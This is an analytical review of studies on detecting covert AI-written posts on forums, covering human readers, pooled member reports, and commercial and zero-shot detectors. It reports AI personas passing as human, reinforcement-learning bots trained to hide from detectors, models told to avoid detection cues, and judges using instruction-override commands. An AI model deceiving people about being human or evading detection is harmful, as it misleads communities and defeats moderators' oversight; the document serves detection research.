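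Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, then showed threads from that server to 1,095 people who had not taken part. Each person read two threads, with the first five replies in each, and clicked on every reply that seemed to come from a bot. They were right 42% of the time, as were the people who had spent days on the server.

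The 42% accuracy, which is lower than coin-tossing would produce, may mostly show that people are slow to suspect a bot. Bots had written 2,566 of the server's 3,025 replies, or 85%. If the threads in the survey had a similar mix, someone who marked every reply as bot-written would have scored 85%, and someone who marked 39% of them at random would have scored 42%. On a forum where nearly everyone is human, the same habit would produce high accuracy and very low recall. The survey also gives little sign that some readers are especially good at recognising bots. Only 54 people sorted all five replies in a thread correctly, when coin-tossing would have produced about 67.

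Newer studies generally find that readers are poor at recognising AI-written text, but the quality of the studies varies. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found no difference between people's ratings of human and machine-written news fragments, but two problems make it unwise to rely on this study. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which leaves very little human text for comparison. The published numbers also conflict. If 1,054 participants each judged at least five fragments, they would have made over 5,000 judgements, but the paper reports 2,318.

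Zhao and colleagues provide much better evidence. They showed 3,824 people a short story and two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a model. Each participant made a single choice. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing, scores fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when participants had to pick out the AI answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick out the human answer.

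A simple statistical model using 12 features, such as punctuation, typos and redundancy, could still separate human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. GPT-5's answers had denser punctuation and fewer typos than people's, but readers made little use of either clue. They failed partly through inattention, which they could in principle correct. However, the answers came from a comprehension test, and nobody had told GPT-5 to sound like a person, as a covert operator would.

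### Questioning a suspect

A member who doubts an account can reply to it with questions. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested how well people recognise AI when they can question it. The 284 participants were psychology students and paid online volunteers. A judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The researchers instructed some models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. As a check, they also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

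| AI system | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Questioning seems to help people detect a model that has no persona. Judges in this study, who could question GPT-4o, identified it 79% of the time, compared with 66% for readers of its Reddit threads in the Collective Turing Test. Neither test gave GPT-4o a persona, but the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Covert participants normally have a persona, and when GPT-4.5 was given one, judges found it more convincing than the actual people.

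Most judges also asked ineffective questions. In 61% of games they made small talk, for example about the other party's job or day, and a model can easily invent answers to such questions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Judges did best when they said something bizarre to see how the other party would react, or tried a command meant to override a model's instructions, but few did either. Verdicts were also more accurate when judges paid attention to how the other party handled questions, or noticed that it didn't know something any AI would know.

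Tests on newer models are harder to find. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses Jones and Bergen's transcripts to test language models as judges, so it adds no new human conversations. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and 19 AI agents chatted in groups of four for three minutes, then said which participants they thought were human. The agents used small open models, much less capable than the best models of 2026. People wrote about five words per message and made twice as many spelling errors as the agents, whose messages were over three times as long.

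Di Maio and colleagues report that the human judges were 72% accurate, but only half of the participants they identified as human were human. If the 72% counts individual verdicts, as seems likely, a judge who called every participant an AI would therefore have scored the same. The paper also describes a 2023 online game, *Human or Not?*, in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot. Players were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot.

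On a forum, a suspected AI account can also ignore questions. The Zurich accounts almost never posted twice in the same thread, so a member who asked one of them a strange question would probably have got no reply. The silence would not have shown whether the account was run by a language model, because people often abandon threads too.

### Readers who use language models every day

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can recognise AI text. They paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles of up to about 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing.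 Five readers who often used them for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones.

The researchers then gave these five experts harder articles: some by a different company's model, some paraphrased, some by OpenAI's newer reasoning model, o1-pro, and some by o1-pro when told to avoid the signs the experts looked for. The experts' majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, though individually they were less reliable.

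| Expert | Recall, all articles | False positive rate, all articles | Recall, o1-pro | Recall, o1-pro told to avoid the signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 7% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 59% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 97% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 1% | 93% | 93% |

Expert 3 did well until o1-pro began to use contractions and slang, which this reader took as signs of a human writer. Expert 2 relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. When the AI articles came from Claude, Anthropic's model, which overuses different words, Expert 2 missed a fifth of them and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. So expertise can depend on a particular model's habits, and the reader may not notice when those habits change.

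#### Would it work on comments?

Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, and there are reasons to expect readers to do worse on them. The experts' explanations mentioned vocabulary most often (53%), followed by sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%) and how quotations sounded (22%). An article of several hundred words can contain many such clues, but a 40-word comment may have no quotation, no conclusion and none of the overused words. The human articles were also edited, professional prose, whereas slang and carelessness are normal on a forum, and those features fooled Expert 3.

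Studies of shorter texts have had mixed results. In *LLM or Human?*, most of the readers had doctorates or were working towards one, and all had used language models. They read abstracts written by people, generated by a small Llama model, or written by people and edited by the model. The 33 readers who had to guess the source were right 35 times out of 98, close to the 33 or so expected from random guessing among three options. They recognised only 3 of the 33 fully generated abstracts. The model followed guidelines from ACM, a computing society, which recommends 150 to 200 words for an abstract, not far below the Zurich comments' median of 226. Forum comments may be easier to recognise, though, because abstracts follow a formula whoever writes them.

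*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Two raters read survey answers and suspected that 17.9% of respondents in the main part of the study had used a language model. Their verdicts mostly matched the researchers' other checks, with 17 disagreements. However, nobody knew for certain who had used a model, and the researchers attributed the raters' success to respondents not trying to hide their use of one.

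On average, the five experts individually caught 87% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. Suppose they did equally well on posts. If 4.4% of the posts they read were AI text, the share Pangram found on Reddit, about 42% of the posts they flagged would be AI. At the 0.2% base rate of the Zurich comments, 3% would be. An expert reader could still help a moderator who already has reason to suspect an account, but would wrongly accuse far too many people while browsing.

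### Do practice, training or confidence help?

Simply using chatbots doesn't reliably make people better at recognising AI writing. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and either chatbot use or knowledge of language models. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but not the human answer, and had no advantage with GPT-4. Unlike most chatbot users, Russell's experts wrote and edited with the models, which means reading a lot of the output closely, and this might explain why they did better. But there were only five experts, and the researchers recruited four of them because they resembled an early top scorer.

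Training readers to recognise AI-written text achieved little in earlier studies. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews this work and reports accuracy of only about 55% after training for text by GPT-3. Feedback seems to work better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Some participants learned after every pair whether they had been right, while others had to wait until the end. Those who got immediate feedback became significantly more accurate, although they were not told what to look for and had only 17 scored pairs to learn from.

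This training requires few resources, and the passages were closer in length to forum posts than Russell's articles were. A community could build a similar exercise from its own old posts and AI-generated imitations of them. It would have to keep updating the imitations, since a reader who has learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing may be no better prepared for the next model than Expert 2 was for Claude. Ordinary moderation can't replace this exercise, because moderators rarely find out whether their suspicions were correct.

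Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in people who have had no feedback. In the Czech experiment, people without feedback made the most errors when they felt most certain, but this problem largely disappeared in the group that received immediate feedback. Russell's non-experts rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, only slightly below the experts' 4.39 on the same articles, although the non-experts' accuracy was close to chance. The experts were less confident when the task was harder, giving 15% of their verdicts the lowest possible confidence rating when o1-pro had instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI writing.

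## What happens when members pool their suspicions

One reader's judgment of a forum post is weak evidence, but a forum has many readers. On Reddit, members can report a post or an account to the moderators, and a rule-based program called AutoModerator can also flag posts. Reports and flags go into a shared review list called the modqueue. Moderators of large communities depend on it because they can't read every thread, according to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025).

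Several reports can be much better evidence than one, depending mostly on whether the people reporting tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why several readers can beat one

Suppose that each reader is right 61% of the time, as in the Collective Turing Test, and that their mistakes are unrelated. A majority of five such readers would be right 70% of the time, a majority of 25 about 87%, and a majority of 101 about 99%. Because each reader is right more often than wrong, unrelated mistakes are less likely to form a majority as the group grows.

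In Russell and colleagues' test, the majority verdict of five expert readers was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Individually, the readers misjudged between 4% and 21% of the articles. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have been wrong on one or two articles, so the result came close to what unrelated mistakes would produce. The readers relied on different clues and seldom made the same mistake.

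Discussion, like voting, can help. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, gave 49 freelancers 14 three-paragraph news articles. A language model had written one paragraph in each. The freelancers first tried to identify that paragraph on their own, then discussed the same articles in groups of two or three. In the groups that talked without outside help, accuracy rose from 46% to 55%, compared with 33% for guessing. A chatbot that prompted other groups to explain their reasoning made no significant difference.

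If three people who are each right 46% of the time voted independently, their majority would be right about 51% of the time, so discussion may have helped beyond the effect of voting. But nobody took the test twice alone, so part of the gain could have come from seeing the articles a second time. The models were also old: GPT-2 and GPT-3.5.

### When readers share a mistake

Pooling strengthens whatever tendency the readers already have. If they are only guessing, as Loth and colleagues concluded about readers of news fragments, a thousand votes are no more accurate than one. If they are wrong more often than right, adding votes makes the majority less accurate. Suppose a member writes careful, formal English and only 40% of readers recognise the posts as human. A majority of 25 such readers would judge that member human just 15% of the time.

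Pooling suspicions doesn't improve accuracy when members copy each other. If one member posts "this is a bot" and 24 others agree without checking, the thread appears to contain 25 independent opinions but is only as accurate as the first one.

In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) asked crowd workers, students and computer scientists to pick out fake profiles on Facebook and on Renren, a Chinese social network. Majority voting brought the false positive rate down to 2% or less in every group. But on the same Renren profiles, the vote missed 3% of the fakes among computer scientists and 63% among crowd workers. Voting removed false accusations because they were scattered, but it could not catch the fakes that most of the crowd workers believed.

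### An experiment with 80 hidden bots

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of pooled reports. It analyses data from an experiment described by Kumar and colleagues (2025). The experiment ran for five days on DartPost, a social network built for research.

The researchers recruited 225 people in the United States, of whom 86 became active and 32 took part every day. The network also had 80 bots, for a total of 305 accounts. The bots belonged to four campaigns, each promoting a view on a topic such as a wealth tax or the safety of genetically modified food.

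The software controlling the bots had learned by trial and error which actions earned rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. It earned rewards for gaining human followers and shifting opinions, and penalties when an automatic detector suspended an account. It could make a bot post, like, follow or stay quiet, or activate a reserve account. It had therefore learned to hide the bots' behaviour from a detector, not to write in a way that would fool readers. The experiment is good evidence about how reports accumulate, but much weaker evidence about how well a crowd recognises a language model's prose.

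At the end of each day, participants reported in a survey which accounts they suspected of being bots. They could earn a bonus for accurate answers, but nobody told them whether they were right.

| Reports an account received | Accounts | Bots among them | Chance that the account is a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 38 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 30 | 14 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 19 | 12 | 0.632 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 0.857 |
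| 3, or 5 or more | 21 | 10 | 0.48 |

La Gatta and colleagues gave the probabilities for zero, one, two and four reports, and the last row follows by subtraction from the totals. In the first four rows, the chance rises steadily with each report, but the highest figure is based on seven accounts, and the last row does not fit the pattern.

Their test of a simple rule, which treats an account as a bot once it has received a certain number of reports, was also less encouraging. Raising the threshold from one report to three increased precision from 58% to 67%, but at five reports it fell back to 61%. Recall dropped from 53% to 18% over the same range. (These figures imply slightly more accounts with repeated reports than the table does, perhaps because the two analyses counted repeats differently.) La Gatta and colleagues call the number of reports a reliable though imperfect indicator in their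 results, but say in their conclusion that it is not reliable.

Even the threshold of five reports would have flagged nine of the 86 active participants. If mistaken reports had been random, hardly anyone innocent would have received that many. Something about those nine people apparently misled several reporters, or the same reporters day after day.

#### Giving better reporters more weight

La Gatta and colleagues then weighted each report by the reporter's F1 score, so a report from someone with a good record counted more. They flagged an account once the weights of the reports against it added up to an average reporter's score.

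The weighting was a useful improvement over flagging every account that had at least one report. It raised precision from 58% to 67% and barely changed recall. It spared 11 of the 31 people whom the simple rule had wrongly flagged, and missed one of the 42 bots that rule had caught.

A forum would struggle to match that result, though. The researchers scored each reporter using the correct answers for the same accounts that the reports were about. They justify this by comparing it to a platform that periodically audits its reporters. But a platform would have to rely on earlier cases, and it rarely learns whether the accounts in those cases were covert participants.

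#### No sign of learning

Participants made only five reports on the first day, all wrong. They did better on the second day but did not improve after that. Five days is a short time, but they probably stopped improving mainly because they had no feedback, unlike the Czech readers who improved.

People who directed more of their likes and follows at bots were better at identifying bots. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that people learn how bots behave by dealing with them. Another possible explanation is that someone who deals mainly with bots has more bots to report and fewer people to accuse by mistake.

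#### The bots nobody reported

Participants never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the 80 bots. No method of counting or weighting reports can find an account that nobody reported, so any such method could have caught at most the other 42 bots, or 53% of the total.

La Gatta and colleagues attribute this gap to participants looking at only some of the accounts, not to any special caution. The conditions also favoured detection. The network was tiny, more than a quarter of its accounts were bots, participants were supposed to spend at least half an hour a day on it, and the researchers asked them for suspects every evening.

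### What the crowd's precision would be on a real forum

With weighted reports, the crowd's precision was 0.672, meaning that about two thirds of the accounts it flagged in the test were bots. Precision depends on the share of accounts that are bots (the base rate), which the paper's results show was very high in the test, so the figure may not hold in communities where bots are rarer.

One of the software detectors in the comparison called every account a bot, and its precision was 0.513. When a detector flags everything, its precision equals the base rate, so about half of the tested accounts were bots. La Gatta and colleagues write that they assessed the crowd on all 305 accounts, but then the base rate would have been 26%. The crowd's precision, recall and accuracy fit a test on 166 accounts, made up of the 80 bots and the 86 active participants. (The software's figures fit 156 accounts,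 so the comparison may not have used quite the same set for both.)

On 166 accounts, the crowd found 41 of the 80 bots, a recall of 51%, and wrongly flagged 20 of the 86 people, a false positive rate of 23%. Its precision at other base rates would be

(base rate × 0.51) ÷ (base rate × 0.51 + (1 − base rate) × 0.23).

| Share of accounts that are bots | Precision of the crowd's flags |
|---|---|
| 48% (the test) | 67% |
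| 10% | 20% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.2% | 0.4% |

On a forum with 10,000 accounts, of which 100 were bots, such a crowd would find 51 bots and wrongly flag about 2,300 people.

A real community would accuse far fewer than a quarter of its members, but that alone would not improve precision. At a given base rate, precision depends on the ratio of the rate at which the crowd flags bots to the rate at which it flags people, which was about 2.2. If members made a tenth as many false accusations but also found a tenth as many bots, precision at a base rate of 1% would still be about 2%. None of the simple report thresholds had a better ratio than the weighted reports.

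### Combining the crowd with software

La Gatta and colleagues compared the crowd with several automatic detectors. Some used features such as posting frequency and follower counts, and others used a language model to judge each account. The researchers first ran the detectors without training them on any accounts from the experiment.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
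| Crowd, weighted reports | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.645 |
| BotBuster, trained on Twitter accounts from 2020 | 0.564 | 0.600 | 0.582 | 0.558 |
| Language model, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.484 | 0.481 |
| Language model, Mistral 24B | 0.513 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.513 |
| Random forest, trained on accounts from 2011 | 0.513 | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.513 |

The crowd had the best precision and accuracy. The random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, had the best F1 score, even though it labeled every account a bot. When half of the accounts are bots, a detector can score well on F1 by flagging every account, so F1 is a poor measure here.

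The crowd and the software agreed on only about half of the accounts, hardly more than chance would produce. La Gatta and colleagues conclude that people and software notice different things and so find different bots. The low agreement could also mean that both methods were close to guessing.

The researchers then trained the detectors on four fifths of the experiment's accounts at a time and tested them on the remaining fifth, and performance improved a great deal. The best software-only combination, a weighted average of the detectors' scores, reached a precision of 0.831 and a recall of 0.675. Adding the human reports to that average raised precision to 0.871 and left recall unchanged. Both versions found 54 of the 80 bots, but the human reports reduced the number of people wrongly flagged from about 11 to 8.

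La Gatta and colleagues highlight a different combination, meta voting, which takes votes among every possible subgroup of people and detectors. They report that it has the highest F1 score, 0.801, but this can't be right, because its precision is 0.741 and its recall 0.746, and an F1 score is never higher than the average of the two. The correct figure would be about 0.74, slightly below that of the best single detector after training.

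Most of the improvement therefore came from training the software on known bots from the same campaigns. A forum facing a new operator has no such examples. Member reports might supply some, and the researchers also tested this by retraining detectors each day on the accounts the crowd had flagged so far. One detector's F1 score was 20% better on the fourth day than it would have been without retraining, but it had got worse on the second and third days. Early reports were apparently too few or too inaccurate to learn from.

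Even the better combination would mostly flag humans where bots are rare. If it kept wrongly flagging 8 people in 86, and 1% of accounts were bots, about 7% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

### A community that looks for AI on purpose

r/RealOrAI is a subreddit where members try to work out whether images, videos and occasionally sound recordings are real. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied about a year of its activity. The results say nothing direct about text, but they show how a large group reasons when its members can read each other's arguments.

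As a challenge, some members submit an item whose origin they already know and privately tell the answer to the subreddit's declared bot. After 12 hours, the bot posts a score summarizing the commenters' opinions. It reveals the answer once the submitter has provided it. Elmas could compare the group's view with the answer for 285 of these posts.

r/RealOrAI classified 72.3% of the 285 items correctly. It called 55 of the 166 real items AI, a false positive rate of 33%, and missed 24 of the 119 AI items, for a recall of 80%. The DartPost participants missed far more and accused fewer, but in both cases most accusations would be wrong if AI items were rare. At a base rate of 1%, only about 2% of the items that r/RealOrAI called AI would actually be AI.

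Accuracy seemed to depend on how many people gave reasons, but it did not rise steadily with their number. Elmas counted each comment that explained its verdict as a vote. The vote was right for 65% of posts with one such comment, 45% of posts with three, and 85% of posts with four or more. Nine of the 11 mistakes on posts with three were real items judged to be AI, as one would expect when most commenters lean towards suspicion. The groups are small, with 20 posts that had three such comments and 27 that had four or more. Posts that attract many explanations may also be those where somebody found good evidence. As Elmas notes, later commenters could read earlier comments, so some of the agreement may be copying.

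#### Growing suspicion

Over the year, members became more likely to mistake real items for AI, with the odds rising by about 16% a month. They also seemed to miss fewer AI items, so overall accuracy did not change significantly. On a scale where higher scores lean towards AI, the group's score for real items averaged 37%, but it was between 46% and 51% in three months between November 2025 and March 2026.

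The community seems to have lowered its threshold for calling something fake without getting better at telling real from fake. Elmas can't rule out other causes, such as better image generators or a change in what people submitted. If the same thing happened on a forum where almost everyone is human, false accusations would increase much faster than correct ones.

#### Why one member's search can settle a thread

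Most commenters who gave reasons pointed to something visible, such as a strange hand or a blurred background. Only 3.9% traced the item to its source, for example by finding an older copy of a photograph. Yet source tracing appeared in 20.6% of the bot's summaries of each group's reasoning.

Tracing takes effort, whereas anybody can say the hands look wrong. Elmas also points to the rule against giving away the answer to a challenge, but challenges made up only about one post in eight, so the rule probably explains only part of why tracing is rare. And once one person has found the original photograph, nobody else needs to, so a single comment can decide the discussion and dominate the summary.

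Elmas describes the summaries as a filter that keeps the most reliable evidence. Part of the increase may occur because each summary covers several comments. If 3.9% of comments trace a source, a thread with six comments has about a 21% chance of containing at least one that does. But remarks about visible details were no more common in the summaries than in the comments, so the summaries did not include everything. A false claim to have found the source could dominate a thread in the same way.

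Newly generated text usually has no original to find, so members of a text forum can't settle a case with an image search. They can still benefit from one person's decisive discovery. Winston achieved more by tracing the GPT-3 account on r/AskReddit than any number of readers could by saying the answers sounded odd.

### What carries over to forums where nobody is looking

People on DartPost and r/RealOrAI had been asked to find fakes. Members of most forums come for other reasons, and when they call an account a bot, they may not mean it literally.

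In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) studied unprompted bot accusations on Twitter from 2007 to 2022. They collected 22 million English replies containing the word "bot" and used a language model to pick out about 9 million accusations. Until 2016, the words most closely associated with "bot" in these replies included "software" and "script", and users often accused accounts that repeated themselves or sent standard replies. From 2017, the associated words included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". Of the 20 largest groups of accused tweets in 2021, 13 concerned politics.

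The researchers then compared the number of people who had accused each account, 983 in one case, with the account's score from Botometer, a program that estimates how automated a Twitter account looks. If accusations were a good signal, accounts with more accusers should have had higher scores. The correlation was weak before 2017 (0.23, where 1 is a perfect match) and almost disappeared afterwards (0.08).

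Botometer also makes mistakes, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the accusers were wrong. The study period also ended just as ChatGPT appeared, and members today have more reason to suspect a machine. But the change in vocabulary suggests that people tend to call an account a bot because they disagree with it, and pooling suspicions can't correct a mistake that members share. An unpopular member could collect dozens of accusations this way and face the consequences of being wrongly accused, while a covert participant that agreed with everyone might receive none.

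Private reports are probably less prone to copying than public accusations, since members normally can't see what others have reported. They also avoid starting the arguments that r/ChangeMyView's rules seem designed to prevent. Three separate reports about one account, each giving a different reason, give a moderator better evidence than a thread in which 30 people repeat the same reason.

The coverage gap is likely to be much wider on a real forum than on DartPost. Each of the Zurich accounts that survived Reddit's bans posted only about once a day, nearly always in a different thread. Few readers would have seen the same account twice, and those who had a slight doubt about one comment had little reason to report it.

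## Software that judges a text, and how it holds up as models improve

A text classifier can score every comment on a forum, usually between 0 and 1, while members can report only the comments they read. The best commercial classifiers make few mistakes on passages of several hundred words, even when recent models wrote them. They do worse on short comments, and much worse when an operator has fine-tuned a model to write like the forum's members.

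### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far, and usually picks one of the more probable ones. People choose improbable words more often. Some detectors use this difference:

1. The software splits the text into tokens.
2. A language model, which may not be the one that wrote the text, calculates how probable each token was, given the tokens before it.
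3. The software takes the logarithm of each probability and averages them.
4. If the average is above a threshold, the software flags the text.

If a text begins "I left my keys on the", a model might give "table" a probability of 0.2 as the next word and "giraffe" a probability of 0.00001. The natural logarithms are −1.6 and −11.5, so a text with many unlikely words gets a much lower average log probability.

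Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, used OpenAI's GPT-2 to score passages of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The average log-probability per token was −3.46 for the human passages and −3.00 for the AI passages. Researchers often convert such averages into perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing from at each step. The perplexity is about 32 for the human passages and 20 for the AI passages.

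Newer versions of this method adjust for how predictable a topic is. Fast-DetectGPT compares each token with the alternatives the scoring model predicts at that point. Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models. Researchers call all these methods "zero-shot" because they need no training on examples of AI writing.

Detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT need a suitable scoring model. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) applied Fast-DetectGPT to tweets by a small Llama model that they had fine-tuned. The AUROC was 0.815 when the fine-tuned model did the scoring, but 0.586 when GPT-2 did. Moderators almost never have access to the model that the operator of a covert account uses.

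### Training on labelled examples

The other main kind of detector learns from texts whose origin is known. Its developers collect human writing, preferably from before ChatGPT, and have language models write texts on similar subjects. A neural network scores each text, and the training program adjusts the network whenever the score doesn't match the text's known origin. After many rounds, the developers test the network on texts left out of training.

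Nobody has to tell the network what to look for, so it can pick up differences that a simple measure of predictability misses. But it can also learn accidental differences. If all the human examples were reviews and all the AI examples were essays, it might just learn to recognise essays.

Emi and Spero (2024), the founders of Pangram Labs, describe a method for training a detector on its own mistakes. They run the detector on a large collection of human texts and pick out the ones it wrongly flags as machine-written. A language model then writes a counterpart to each, similar in topic and length, and they train the detector on both. They report that this greatly reduced false positives, especially on reviews.

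Commercial products don't always fit into one category. Epoch AI, a research group, describes Pangram and Originality.ai as trained classifiers. It says GPTZero relies on perplexity and on "burstiness", meaning how much predictability varies within a text. GPTZero presumably uses other information too, because its results are much better than those of simple predictability scores.

### From a score to a verdict

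The usual way to choose a detector's threshold is to score texts that people definitely wrote and decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

Janga and Zhan's figures show how many AI passages a detector misses when its threshold is set to limit false positives. The scores of their 200-token passages had a standard deviation of 0.42 for human passages and 0.46 for AI passages. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold of −2.77 wrongly flags 5% of the human passages. The average AI passage scores below that threshold, at −3.00, so the detector catches only about 31% of them. The measured recall was slightly better, at 36%. Raising the threshold to −2.48 reduces the false positive rate to 1%, but recall falls to about 13%.

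A detection threshold that suits one kind of writing may not suit another. Janga and Zhan set one threshold for 50-token passages from Wikipedia, news articles and product reviews combined, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. With the simple predictability score, that threshold wrongly flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages. A forum that uses a detector's standard threshold therefore can't assume that the advertised error rate applies to its members.

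### Why a short comment gives little to measure

A detector that averages over tokens gives a much noisier result for ten tokens than for 200, because one unusual word can change the average of a short text. In general, the text must be four times as long to halve the noise.

If the average score for human texts stays the same at every length, a threshold set on long texts wrongly flags a much larger share of short ones. Janga and Zhan calculated that a threshold with a 1% false positive rate at 200 tokens would have a rate of 5% at 100 tokens, 12% at 50 and 30% at 10. Binoculars behaved roughly this way. When they set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate at 200 tokens, it wrongly flagged 29% of 10-token human passages.

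The simple predictability score had the opposite problem. Human passages scored much lower when they were short, presumably because the scoring model had little context for predicting the first few words. The same procedure therefore flagged only 1% of the 10-token human passages but missed nearly all of the AI ones.

Setting a separate threshold for each text length controls the false positive rate but doesn't make short texts easier to classify. The next table shows recall when Janga and Zhan aimed for a 5% false positive rate at every length.

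| Length | Recall, simple predictability score | Recall, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| 50 tokens | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 tokens | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| 200 tokens | 36.3% | 59.1% |

At 10 tokens, the simple score was no better than flagging 5% of texts at random, which would catch 5% of the AI ones. Janga and Zhan estimate that it would need about 1,100 tokens, or roughly 800 words, to reach a recall of 80%. They assume, but did not test, that longer passages behave like 200-token ones. The median comment in the Zurich experiment was 226 words, longer than anything in the table but much shorter than 800 words.

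Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should return "not enough text" when a text is too short for it to reach a useful recall. This seems a sensible rule for forums, where a confident label on a two-line reply could start an argument that nobody can settle. However, they tested only zero-shot methods, using GPT-2 and another small, old model for scoring, and trained classifiers need much less text.

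### How accurate commercial detectors are

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is one of the most detailed independent audits of detection software. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, in six genres, and had four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a counterpart to every passage. They then ran all the passages through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free detector that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output.

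In each cell below, the first figure is the share of human texts the detector wrongly flagged. The second is the share of AI texts it missed, averaged over the four models.

| Texts | Average human length | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages under 50 words, several genres | under 50 words | 1.2% / 1.7% | 2.4% / 9.5% | not measured |
| Product reviews | 80 words | 0.5% / 0.4% | 2.4% / 3.3% | 1.7% / 1.0% |
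| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% / 0.8% | 1.0% / 4.0% | 2.2% / 3.3% |
| Blog posts | 199 words | 0% / 0.4% | 0.5% / 2.4% | 0% / 0.7% |
| News articles | 460 words | 0.1% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.3% / 0.4% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 1.0% | 0.3% / 0.2% |

These results are far better than those of the zero-shot methods or most human readers. On blog posts, which are close in length to the Zurich comments, Pangram made almost no mistakes. Errors increase as the texts get shorter, especially for GPTZero. Originality.ai rejected some of the passages under 50 words, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that test.

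The table is probably too favourable to the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds after seeing the correct answers. For each detector and genre, they used the threshold that gave the largest gap between recall and false positive rate. For Pangram on restaurant reviews, that threshold was 0.002, so the audit counted a review as AI even if Pangram scored it 0.01.

With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model. Most of the misses were probably short texts. Gemini's restaurant reviews, for example, scored only 0.80 higher on average than the human ones. If most scores were close to 0 or 1, Pangram would have missed nearly a fifth of those reviews.

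The audit found no false positives in 1,992 passages, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. The audit therefore can't confirm Pangram's own figure of one in 10,000, which estimates of the amount of AI text on Reddit rely on.

Raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms can leave it unable to flag anything. GPTZero gave 0.7% of the human passages a score above 0.9, and when Jabarian and Imas limited the false positive rate to 0.5%, it could meet the limit only by flagging nothing. Under the same limit, Pangram missed fewer than 0.4% of the AI texts, while Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, depending on the model.

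*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors very rarely labelled a whole essay as AI. But also counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts made GPTZero's false positive rate about ten times higher. A forum that wants to find AI-assisted posts would need to use those less reliable labels.

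### Have newer models become harder to detect?

Epoch AI repeated this kind of test with the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors and with newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each that 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022.

Each model wrote one set of passages from a short, plain prompt. For another set, it received five passages by one of the authors and had to imitate that person's style.

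| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, plain prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitated blog posts missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

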